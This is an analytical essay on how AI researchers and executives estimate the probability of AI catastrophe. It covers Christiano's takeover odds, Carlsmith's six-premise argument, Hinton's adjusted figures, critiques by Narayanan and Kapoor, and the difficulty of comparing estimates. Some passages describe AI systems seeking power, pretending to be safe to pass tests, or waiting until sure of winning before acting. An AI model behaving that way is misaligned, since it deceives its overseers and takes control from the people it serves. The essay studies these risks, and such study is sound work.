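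He also told the Toronto audience that for most of them, the most likely cause of death was "an AI accident". Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths there. For AI to overtake it, an average listener's chance of dying in an AI accident would have to be at least 20 percent, since cancer would then kill a quarter of the remaining 80 percent. In 2023 he put the chance of a takeover killing most humans at only 11 percent. If he still thinks that about half of takeovers would do so, the remark implies a lifetime takeover risk of around 40 percent. He may not have worked this out before speaking, and "accident" could include more than takeovers, so quoting 40 percent as his estimate would be a mistake.

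The expected speed of progress matters as well as the date. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and be made safe. In a gradual take-off, people can find and fix a failure in a fairly weak system before they build a stronger one. A jump to superintelligence within months would leave little time for that, and Christiano says it would make alignment harder and failure more harmful. Someone who comes to expect such a jump should probably raise their estimate of the danger as well as expect it sooner.

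Christiano almost certainly expects superintelligence sooner than he did in 2023. He probably also thinks it is somewhat more dangerous, but the increase is small compared with how much he said in 2023 that his estimates varied from day to day. One reason he gave for the shift was the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

### Responses to the lectures

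The press criticised Christiano's position at OpenAI more than his argument. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, portrays him as helping to build the technology he warns about. Dellinger also notes that some of the researchers raising the alarm work for non-profits that need donations, and that urgency helps fundraising, though he thinks focusing only on that would be too cynical. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, asks why people with such beliefs aren't "ripping the wires out of the walls".

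Christiano put the three-year risk at about 50 percent at full speed and 15 percent with realistic precautions. If those estimates are right, developers' behavior changes the risk by about 35 percentage points, and someone with even slight influence over a leading developer might do a lot of good. He gave roughly this reason for joining the board, saying that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion.

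It is less certain that he will have that influence. An agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general gives his committee the authority to halt a model's release. But a reader of his September statement pointed out that most of the danger comes from training models and running them internally, before any release. Christiano's own scenario also begins at that stage.

Other AI safety researchers worried that the job would make Christiano less candid. One, who had also once worked with OpenAI, resigned from Constellation, a community of AI safety researchers, over the appointment. He thought AI companies had captured much of the field and that Christiano was in effect committing not to speak honestly about them. When asked, Christiano confirmed publicly for the first time that he had signed OpenAI's standard non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021. He said he no longer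 held any OpenAI shares.

Readers also disagreed about how the appointment had affected his tone. Some thought he had softened the September statement because he was a director, while another found it stark compared with his earlier writing. They could both be right, and the 4 and 15 percent estimates may be lower than those he would have published as an outsider. But he was still on the board in November when he told a theatre audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

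## How do people arrive at these numbers, and can the reasoning support them?

Paul Christiano says he has no model behind his probabilities, and most other people who state probabilities don't have one either. They think about everything they know and pick a figure that seems right. A few people break the catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities of those steps. Others start with their own answer and move it towards what well-informed people around them think. Many combine these methods.

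### Judging the whole question at once

A mechanic makes an overall judgement when she listens to an engine and says "that's probably the gearbox." She may be unable to explain how she knows, but she is often right because she has listened to hundreds of engines and then taken them apart. AI researchers may know their subject as well as she knows hers, but nobody has been able to check hundreds of predictions about superintelligence against what happened.

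The judgement usually rests on an argument, but the argument rarely leads to a particular number. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports Geoffrey Hinton's argument that AI systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them, not people's well-being. He argues that even if nobody has bad intentions, a system might work out subgoals, or intermediate steps, that give it a reason to get rid of people. Someone could accept this argument and put the chance of that happening at 2 percent or at 60 percent.

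Eliezer Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom), even though his own is above 95 percent. In a comment reproduced in the post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he says he doesn't force his intuitions into such numbers because doing so may "do violence to your own mind". He adds that most people lack the training to state a meaningful probability, and that the figure now works like "some sort of weird astrological sign". Training does help people give better probabilities, but they practise on questions whose answers they can later check, such as who will win an election, and it's unclear how much of that skill carries over to predicting extinction.

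In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio put the probability of catastrophe at around 20 percent and explained part of his reasoning. He thought AI had an even chance of reaching human level within a decade. He also thought it more likely than not that AI, or people using it, would attack humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these probabilities gives more than 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, so he must have included another factor, perhaps the chance that humanity would fight off the attack.

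### Joe Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a much more careful calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the outcome.

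He had in mind a system that would be better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It would also make plans, carry them out, and understand how having power over people could help.

Each of his six probabilities assumes that all the earlier premises are true. For example, the 40 percent for the fifth premise is his probability that AI permanently disempowers humanity, given that AI systems have already sought power and done more than a trillion dollars of damage.

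| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | Progress may be slower than he expects |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised tools may do the work instead |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% | Training may remove most power-seeking, and tests may reveal the rest |
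| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller accidents may prompt people to act in time |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | The world may get its act together |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | A future run by AI might turn out well |

Carlsmith found the third premise especially hard to judge. A system only has to be safe in the situations it will meet, not in every imaginable one, which makes safety easier to achieve. But developers using current methods search for systems that do well on some measurable test, and they don't directly control or understand the goals of the systems they find. An unsafe system might look attractive because it was pretending to be safe. It might also be so profitable that its owners knowingly took the risk, especially if they feared a competitor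 would go first.

The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. By the figures Carlsmith cites, it is more than the cost of Chernobyl (about $770 billion) and much less than the cost of Covid-19 to the United States (about $16 trillion). Damage on that scale would leave nearly everybody alive and governments still working, which is why Carlsmith gives less than even odds that it would lead to disempowerment.

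He rounded the product to 5 percent and thought he might add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that involve power-seeking but don't fit all six premises. In May 2022, about a year after making the report public, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

He didn't specify in the note which premises he had changed. If he had become certain of the first two, which concern whether powerful AI is coming, the product would be 9.9 percent. If he had instead doubled the third, which concerns how hard it is to make safe, from 40 to 80 percent, the product would be 10.3 percent. Readers need to know which view he changed to decide whether to follow him. Without revised premises, the new figure is an overall judgement like anyone else's.

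### How far small disagreements move the product

If Carlsmith had raised each of his original probabilities by ten percentage points, and the last one to 100 percent, he would have got about 13 percent:

0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.127

If Carlsmith had lowered his probability for each premise by ten points, he would have got 1.6 percent. Two people could differ from him by that small amount on every premise, one lower and one higher, and the second would end up with a risk nearly eight times as high as the first. Carlsmith himself tested low and high values for each premise and got answers from about 1 to about 40 percent. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he happened to be thinking about.

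People can also disagree about how to combine the uncertainties. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund, Bates argues that averages mislead when the probability of each step could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6 percent, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent.

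An invented example shows why the method matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step is equally likely to have a probability of 1 percent or 50 percent, independently of the other. The average for each step is 25.5 percent, and multiplying the averages gives 6.5 percent. But in three of the four possible combinations, the risk is 0.5 percent or less. The average is high only because the fourth gives 25 percent.

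So the risk can average 6.5 percent even if it is probably tiny. Someone who has to decide now, without knowing which combination is real, should use the 6.5 percent, because it weights the dangerous combination by its probability. The shape Bates describes is mainly a reason to do more research, since research that could rule out the dangerous combination would be very valuable.

### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

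Many people who worry about AI think Carlsmith's method biases the estimate downward. One reason is that the steps are correlated, and people are bad at imagining that the earlier ones have already come true. If AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions, the precautions were evidently poor, and the chance of something worse should go up a lot. Someone who doesn't fully account for this will give the next step too low a probability.

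Treating connected steps as independent can cause a large error. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong. Each has a 10 percent chance if alignment is easy and an 80 percent chance if it is hard. Someone who treats the three as independent will give each the average, 45 percent, and multiply to get 9 percent. The correct answer is about 26 percent, because all three have a 51 percent chance of going wrong if alignment is hard (0.8³), and there is a 50 percent chance that it is.

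The number of steps also affects the result, because most people hesitate to call anything more than 90 percent likely. Ten steps at 90 percent each multiply to about 35 percent, so a sceptic who wants a small answer can get one by adding steps.

The chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster, such as somebody building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his result a lower bound even for power-seeking AI. He also leaves out catastrophes in which AI helps people do harm, which are a large part of what Dario Amodei means by his 25 percent.

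*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a more fundamental criticism, that Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for humanity to fail rather than what would have to happen for it to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The reviewer compares this with a point from alignment researcher Nate Soares, who thinks it may be more natural to see the risk as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough.

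If humanity must get six things right and has a 90 percent chance with each, the chance of getting all six right is 53 percent, so the risk is 47 percent. The reluctance to assign probabilities above 90 percent, which made the risk look small before, now makes it look big. This suggests that a chain is biased against whichever outcome its author puts at the end, not that the true risk is high. Someone who got 5 percent from one version and 47 percent from the other would know that at least one set of probabilities was wrong.

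Carlsmith checked his estimate by cutting the six premises to three, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. He also restated the argument in terms of humanity being fine and made sure the answers matched. He conceded that the check was weak because he already had the original six premises in mind.

A reader of Carlsmith's forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought that 95 percent confidence in avoiding such a disaster was "an awful lot". But much of that confidence comes from the 35 percent chance Carlsmith gave that nobody would be able to build the systems by 2070. If the systems can be built by then, his figures imply a risk of about 8 percent (0.051 ÷ 0.65). The reader may find that too low as well, but would then be disputing the risk if the systems can be built, rather than the overall risk.

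This kind of exchange is the best reason to write out the steps, because others can then say which premise they doubt. Carlsmith wanted to make disagreement productive, and he pointed out that people who forecast the conclusion directly may also be overlooking how many things have to happen. Nathan Lambert, who thinks extinction isn't worth discussing but worries about attacks on infrastructure, might accept the fourth premise and give the fifth a probability close to zero. Yann LeCun would probably reject the third, because he expects engineers to make AI safe as they build it. If both men said only that the risk is tiny, readers couldn't tell that different evidence would change their minds.

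The objections are good reasons to distrust the 5 percent figure, and to think it is more likely too low than too high for AI takeover as a whole. Even so, they don't justify preferring a gut feeling, which can go wrong in the same ways without anybody noticing.

### Geoffrey Hinton's two numbers

Hinton has been unusually open about adjusting his estimate for other people's views. In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with the AI evaluation group METR, he said he actually thought the existential risk was "more than 50 percent", a remark that *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* also quotes. He said he didn't usually give this figure because other people thought the risk was lower, and that he arrived at 10 to 20 percent after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

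Moving towards other people's views is often sensible. If two accountants add up the same column and get different totals, each should suspect that they may have made a mistake. Hinton knows capable people who have seen much the same evidence about AI and worry less, and he can't be sure that the mistake is theirs.

He moved a long way from his own estimate of 50 percent. If the people he knew averaged 5 percent, for example, and he ended up at 15, he would be giving his own estimate a weight of only about 22 percent (0.22 × 50 + 0.78 × 5 ≈ 15). He presumably didn't calculate it like this, but the example shows how much his final number depends on whom he knows. If his friends had averaged 40 percent, the same weights would have given 42 percent, even if his own view of AI were the same.

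People's acquaintances are not a fair sample of opinion. Carlsmith noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being worried about it, and that he had tried to allow for this, though only hazily. Adjusting towards other people's estimates can also count one opinion twice. Elon Musk took his range from Hinton, so if Musk was among the people Hinton was adjusting towards, Hinton was partly adjusting towards his own estimate.

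Shendruk thinks combining estimates is pointless because it turns many baseless numbers into one, which is true if everyone makes the same mistake. If some people guess a cow's weight too high and others too low, their errors partly cancel and the average can be very good. AI researchers' errors probably cancel less well, because the researchers have read the same arguments and talk to each other, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

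The adjusted figure is probably the better one for Hinton to use in his own decisions, but the unadjusted one is more informative for anyone who wants to learn what he thinks about AI. It was helpful that he gave both. His later statements mostly include only the lower range.

| Date | Outcome | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Catastrophic consequences for humanity | None stated | About 10% |
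| June 2024 | "Existential threat", his own view | None stated | More than 50% |
| June 2024 | The same, allowing for other views | None stated | 10 to 20% |
| December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10 to 20% |
| September 2026 | All humans die | Asked about ten years | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| October 2026 | Human extinction | Coming decades | 10 to 20% |

The earliest figure comes from 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) ("Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang"), and the thirty-year one from The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024). The September remark is from an interview on BBC *Newsnight* the day after Evan Hubinger's post. According to 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026) ("'AI godfather' Hinton"), Hinton said it would be silly to put the risk at only 1 percent. He also said he had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now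 in perhaps ten or less.

If he meant 10 percent within ten years, that is more alarming than 10 to 20 percent within thirty, which would amount to about 3.5 to 7 percent in the first ten years if the risk were spread evenly. He probably didn't mean anything so exact, since he told the BBC at the same time that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Axios reports that he also called such figures a "gut feeling" in his "wild guess" remark to CNN.

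These remarks seem to undercut his own figures. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, made the same complaint in September 2026, saying that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the 10 to 20 percent was "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's answer, from an interview with *The Guardian* on 13 October. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that you wouldn't get on a bus if someone told you it had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

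On this account, people use the number mainly as a vivid way to say that the risk is serious, and 8 or 25 percent would convey that equally well. Huang is right that no scientific method produced the number, but that doesn't show that the risk is small.

The bus comparison is less helpful. A bus ride brings a small benefit and another bus will come soon, so even a 1 percent chance of a crash would be far too high. With AI, many people think the benefits are enormous, and people disagree about what would be lost by waiting. A sensible passenger would also ask how anyone knew that the chance was 10 percent, and for a bus the answer might be an inspection report.

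### The case against every number

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that governments shouldn't use these forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on openly releasing AI models. It was written by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom should be able to explain why, and that it can't do so if the forecaster can't explain the forecast. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for one-off events, or to companies and academics making such forecasts.

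Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways in which a forecaster might convince a sceptic. The most common is to point to a set of similar past events, called a reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and a different choice of data might change the estimate by perhaps 20 percent. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't use any of these to work out whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

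A forecaster could also use a reliable theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics, supplemented by data from nuclear tests, shows how large an impact would have to be for its dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how people govern the technology. Some researchers have estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this estimate far less reliable than the asteroid calculation, and the brain comparison doesn't address loss of control.

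Carlsmith chose each of the six probabilities in his argument by judgement, though the argument might look like a theory that supplies them. His reasoning does constrain the answer somewhat, because anyone who accepts all six probabilities can't consistently put the risk below their product.

The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's track record. People trust a good weather forecaster without following her equations, and someone who had been right about many other things might deserve the same trust about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this partly because AI extinction is so unlike the events forecasters have predicted successfully. Few people would prepare for an alien landing, for example, because someone with a superb record on elections said it would happen within a year.

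### Can a track record reveal exaggerated fears?

They add an ingenious mathematical argument, but it proves less than they think. It compares two hypothetical forecasters, F and G. F always knows the true probability of an event. G does too, but never gives a figure below 1 percent, and so exaggerates every risk smaller than that. Each forecasts a large set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent.

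Forecasting contests often use the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and F's average advantage on those events is around a hundredth of a point, so its average advantage over all events is about one ten-thousandth of a point. Luck affects the scores far more than that, and its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing F was better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

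But the numbers are so large mainly because 99 percent of the forecasts in the example are irrelevant. Someone who suspected G of exaggerating would look only at the events G had called very unlikely. Suppose G had given a 1 percent chance to each of a thousand events whose real chance was one in a million. By G's forecasts, about ten of them should have happened, but almost certainly none would have. A thousand forecasts is a lot but not impossible, especially now that AI systems can make them.

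The test would show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks of, say, bank failures and dam collapses, but not whether the same person exaggerates the risk from AI. So the argument about track records depends on the lack of similar events, and that part of the critique is sound.

Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons why estimates may be too high, including that people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to go into AI. They mostly set aside reasons why estimates may be too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. That may be a good rule for politics, but it isn't evidence about the risk, and nobody can call a probability small if it can't be estimated.

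Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable, and why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The essay has no good answer. The claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk is itself a judgement about AI and extinction, with no reference class to support it.

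### Learning from smaller disasters

Harford shares much of this scepticism but thinks we might learn something about larger losses from smaller ones, which are observable. The forecasting project he describes, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, includes losses as small as a billion pounds or a thousand lives.

The same idea could help with Carlsmith's argument, because some of its steps would be visible long before a catastrophe. If AI systems seeking power did $50 billion of damage, the fourth premise would look much more likely if companies carried on as before, and less likely if they withdrew the systems and fixed them. A chain of steps is therefore easier to test than a single figure for extinction, but only in part. The last steps matter most, and people who had recovered from ten small accidents would have learned little about an AI system that waited until it was sure of winning.

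Harford also worries that the most dangerous risks are the ones people stop watching because they are busy with something else, and he mentions nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises. He doubts that the "ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. He is probably right about conversations between two people who already know the subject, and even some defenders of p(doom) agree. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends the question for an employee at a frontier lab, but not for a conversation between well-informed people. An answer below 1 percent calls for a conversation about whether there is a danger, while an answer of 80 percent calls for one about what to do.

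That is a fair defence of asking the question. The same author also thinks an employee who answers below 1 percent is probably unfamiliar with the arguments or "maybe dumb in some ways", which is much less fair, because plenty of people know the arguments and think they are bad. The host of the podcast Doom Debates, who asks all his guests for their p(doom), has conceded that the answer may contain only about one bit of information, as much as a yes or no.

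### What a rough number can decide

The same podcast, Doom Debates, answered Narayanan and Kapoor within about a week. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which people hold degrees of belief about everything and revise them as evidence comes in. This doesn't address their argument, because they accept that people can have degrees of belief about unique events but deny that a government may impose burdens on everybody because of somebody's degree of belief.

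Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for such events can also be useful for policy. A summary of the piece gives two of her reasons: stating probabilities makes it possible to see who is consistently right about AI progress, and probabilities work well alongside other methods, such as planning for several scenarios. The first reason holds for AI progress, where forecasts can be checked every few months, but not for extinction.

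A better reply is that governments have to decide anyway. Suppose a safety rule would cost £200 billion and halve the probability of an AI disaster that would do £10 trillion of damage. If the probability is 1 percent, the rule prevents an expected £50 billion of damage and isn't worth the cost. If it is 10 percent, the rule prevents an expected £500 billion and is worth it. The rule breaks even at 4 percent.

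A minister who rejects this rule as too expensive is therefore acting as if the risk is below 4 percent, even if she has never stated a probability and thinks that nobody can. Sam Altman, who said he didn't know how to estimate the chance of extinction, is in a similar position whenever OpenAI trains a more powerful model. People who decline to give a number still have to weigh the danger against the benefits, and their reasoning is harder for others to criticise.

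The example also shows why a difference between 1 and 10 percent can matter even when neither figure is exact. The minister only needs to know whether the risk is above or below 4 percent. If her advisers' estimates ranged from 6 to 40 percent, she could act without resolving their disagreement. But she couldn't decide using the estimates alone if they ranged from 0.1 to 40 percent, and Narayanan and Kapoor would then have a strong case.

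Not every decision works like this. A government might believe that searching every home without a warrant would prevent some murders, and still refuse because it thought people had a right to be left alone. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about freedom is partly of this kind. Someone who agrees with them could reject a restriction without implying any particular probability of catastrophe, though presumably they would accept it if the risk were high enough.

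They also warn against reasoning that resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell outweighs everything else. If extinction is almost infinitely bad, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would outweigh every other problem a government has. They are right to distrust calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, because a small error in the probability greatly changes the result. But this objection has little force against somebody who believes the risk is 5 percent. People insure against much less likely events without imagining infinite losses.

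The weakest part of the minister's calculation is the claim that the rule would halve the risk. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he says people should want to know the probability of doom given some action. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used asteroids to illustrate the problem. If astronomers found one heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it, so the overall chance of extinction is lower than the chance that an asteroid is on course to hit Earth. It would be absurd to conclude from that lower chance that nobody needs to work on deflection.

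Asteroid risk can be measured against what would happen if people did nothing, but this baseline doesn't work for AI, because doing nothing would mean not building it, and then there would be no risk. Companies also never build AI with no precautions, because customers want products that do what they are told. Christiano's separate estimates for development at full speed and for development with realistic precautions come closer to what a minister needs than a single p(doom).

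## Can the estimates be compared with one another?

The estimates are hard to compare because they mostly answer different questions. Lists of them are easy to find, but a minister can't easily tell from a list whether the estimates agree.

In September 2026 Axios wrote that some of the most influential people in AI had echoed Hubinger's position for years, and cited Hinton, Musk and Amodei. By November, the list could also have included Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds. The table shows what four of these people specified.

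| Who | Outcome | Time horizon | Condition | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly"; no definition | Not stated | Not stated | One figure, 25 percent; earlier a range of 10 to 25 |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | All humans die | Ten years | Not stated | A minimum: more than 10 percent |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, whether or not people die | Three years | Companies build as fast as they can | "something like a coin flip" |
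| Musk, 2024 and 2025 | Varies from AI that "goes bad" to "annihilation" | Not stated | Not stated | A range, 10 to 20 percent, borrowed from Hinton |

Only Christiano's statement has an entry in every column. Ranking the four by number alone puts him first and Hubinger last, but Hubinger is the only one who gives more than a 10 percent chance of literally everyone dying by a particular date. Such a ranking can mislead because not every statement specifies which outcome and period its number covers.

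### Converting to a yearly risk

One way to compare figures with different time horizons is to convert each to a yearly risk. Suppose the risk is the same every year. The chance of getting through *n* years is then the chance of getting through one year, multiplied by itself *n* times. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe over the whole period, the yearly risk is:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*)

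- For Hubinger, 1 − 0.9^(1/10) is about 1.05 percent a year, and this is a minimum.
- For Christiano, 1 − 0.5^(1/3) is about 20.6 percent a year.
- For Amodei and Musk there is no *n*, so there is no answer.

(Simply dividing 50 percent by three would give 16.7 percent, which is too low. The second year's risk applies only to the futures that got through the first.)

On these figures, Christiano seems to be about twenty times as worried as Hubinger. That is almost certainly wrong, partly because the formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, and neither man thinks this is true of AI. A five-year-old might have a 10 percent chance of crashing the family car within fifteen years, which the formula would convert to 0.7 percent a year, but her chance of crashing it this year is much lower. Similarly, Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and worries about systems that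 nobody has built yet.

Suppose Hubinger's risk were exactly 10 percent, with no danger for five years and then 2.1 percent in each of the next five. The risk over the first four years would be zero, but the formula gives 4.1 percent.

Christiano doesn't treat the risk as constant over time either. According to Wells, he told his Toronto audience that "much of the risk is further out", although he thought some of it was immediate. His September estimates also imply that the risk rises from year to year.

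Extending a short forecast into a long one is even less safe. At a constant 20.6 percent a year, the coin flip would become a 90 percent chance of takeover within ten years, which Christiano hasn't claimed. The yearly risk might fall later, for example if people built superintelligence and kept control of it, so someone can reasonably believe that most of the risk lies in the next few years.

Some estimates can be compared without assuming anything about yearly risk, because an event is at least as likely over a longer period as over a shorter one, and a broad outcome is at least as likely as any narrower one it includes. Amodei was estimating roughly the chance of any sort of catastrophe at any time. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent, so his figure for Amodei's broader question must also be above 10 percent. But it could be 12 percent or 70 percent,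 so nobody can tell whether he is more or less worried than Amodei.

### From takeover to extinction

Christiano estimated the chance of a takeover and Hubinger the chance that everyone dies. To get from one to the other, we need a further estimate:

chance of extinction = chance of takeover × chance that everyone dies if there is a takeover + chance of extinction without a takeover

Hardly anyone publishes an estimate of the chance that an AI takeover would kill everyone. In 2023 Christiano thought that about half of takeovers would kill most people. In September 2026 he wrote that most people might, or probably would, die if humanity permanently lost control of superintelligence. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026) ("OpenAI's new director gives a stern warning") translates his remark with 可能, which can mean "might" or "probably". In Toronto he called it "reasonably likely" that many people would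 die. Neither "many" nor "most" means everyone, and almost four billion people could survive even if AI killed most of humanity.

People who agree on the probability of an AI takeover can still disagree widely on the probability of extinction. Two researchers might both put the chance of takeover at 20 percent. One thinks that AI systems in charge would have little reason to exterminate humans, and gives extinction after a takeover a 5 percent chance. The other expects the systems to cover the planet with power stations and datacentres until nobody can live on it, and gives extinction a 90 percent chance. If extinction requires a takeover, the first researcher's overall probability of extinction is 1 percent and the second's is 18 percent.

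Most of the apparent gap between Christiano and Hubinger disappears if we adjust for the condition and the outcome:

| What Christiano's figure covers | Over three years | Per year, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, with development at full speed | 50% | 20.6% |
| Takeover, allowing for precautions (his September estimate) | 15% | 5.3% |
| Most people die (half of takeovers, as he thought in 2023) | 7.5% | 2.6% |
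| Everyone dies (half of those cases, an invented share) | 3.75% | 1.3% |

The last figure is close to Hubinger's minimum of 1.05 percent, so Christiano and Hubinger may agree even though their converted figures differ twentyfold. They could still disagree, because Hubinger's actual estimate may be much higher than his minimum, and Christiano hasn't said how often a takeover would kill everyone.

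An estimate of extinction can also be converted into an estimate of takeover. Hubinger expects the danger to come from superintelligence, so he is probably thinking mainly of extinction that follows a takeover. If half of takeovers killed everyone, his estimate would imply a chance of takeover above 20 percent within ten years.

Press lists tend not to check whether the estimates refer to the same outcome. A 2025 Axios column put Musk's figure next to Amodei's and concluded that the makers of AI see "a 1 in 10, maybe 1 in 5, chance it wipes away our species", although Amodei's range also covered many outcomes that most people would survive.

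### What "non-zero", "very low" and "pretty high" can mean

Comparisons are harder still when people give probabilities in words instead of numbers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had also agreed to the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

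Official definitions don't fully settle what phrases such as "very unlikely" mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 10 percent or less, while American intelligence agencies define it as 5 to 20 percent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked volunteers what probabilities they thought such phrases conveyed in sentences from the climate panel's reports. Their answers tended to be closer to 50 percent than the panel's definitions allow, even when they had the definitions in front of them.

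Sam Altman's "very low" has no official definition. Someone using the intelligence agencies' scale could call Musk's 10 to 20 percent "very unlikely", so the two statements don't necessarily conflict, though Altman probably meant something much lower.

Altman and Demis Hassabis have both called the risk "non-zero", which in conversation usually means "small, but I'm not dismissing it". An Axios explainer wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing everyone in the next decade. Hubinger had said more than 10 percent, so the phrase was true but greatly understated his estimate. Shendruk lists Altman's p(doom) as ">0%" in a table, directly above Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, which makes Altman's phrase look like a measurement.

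Sundar Pichai reportedly called the underlying risk of doom "pretty high". He could have meant 2 percent or 60 percent, because what counts as a high probability depends on what is at stake. A 2 percent chance of rain is low, but a 2 percent chance that your plane will crash is high enough to keep you from boarding.

Sundar Pichai may not have said that the risk is "actually pretty high". The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* quotes him as saying he is optimistic, "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Axios replaced the first few words after "but" with an ellipsis, which reverses the literal meaning, and Windows Central based a headline on that version. Axios may still have preserved what Pichai meant. His next sentence begins with "But" and expresses faith that humanity will rise to meet the moment, which makes more sense if he had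 just admitted to a serious danger. He may have broken off after "that doesn't mean" and started again. The podcast warns that its transcripts may contain errors, so only the recording could settle the question.

Comparisons with other disasters can be just as hard to interpret. According to PauseAI's list, Yann LeCun called doom less likely than an asteroid, while the Axios explainer quotes him as saying it is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in a thousand for nuclear war and about one in a million for asteroids and comets. By those figures, LeCun's nuclear comparison allows a probability up to a thousand times as high as his asteroid comparison does.

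Even an expert forecaster can describe a risk in words instead of giving a probability. Dellinger reports that in November 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he was "very worried" humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. His time horizon is more precise than any given by the company heads, but "very worried" could mean a probability of 5 percent or 50 percent.

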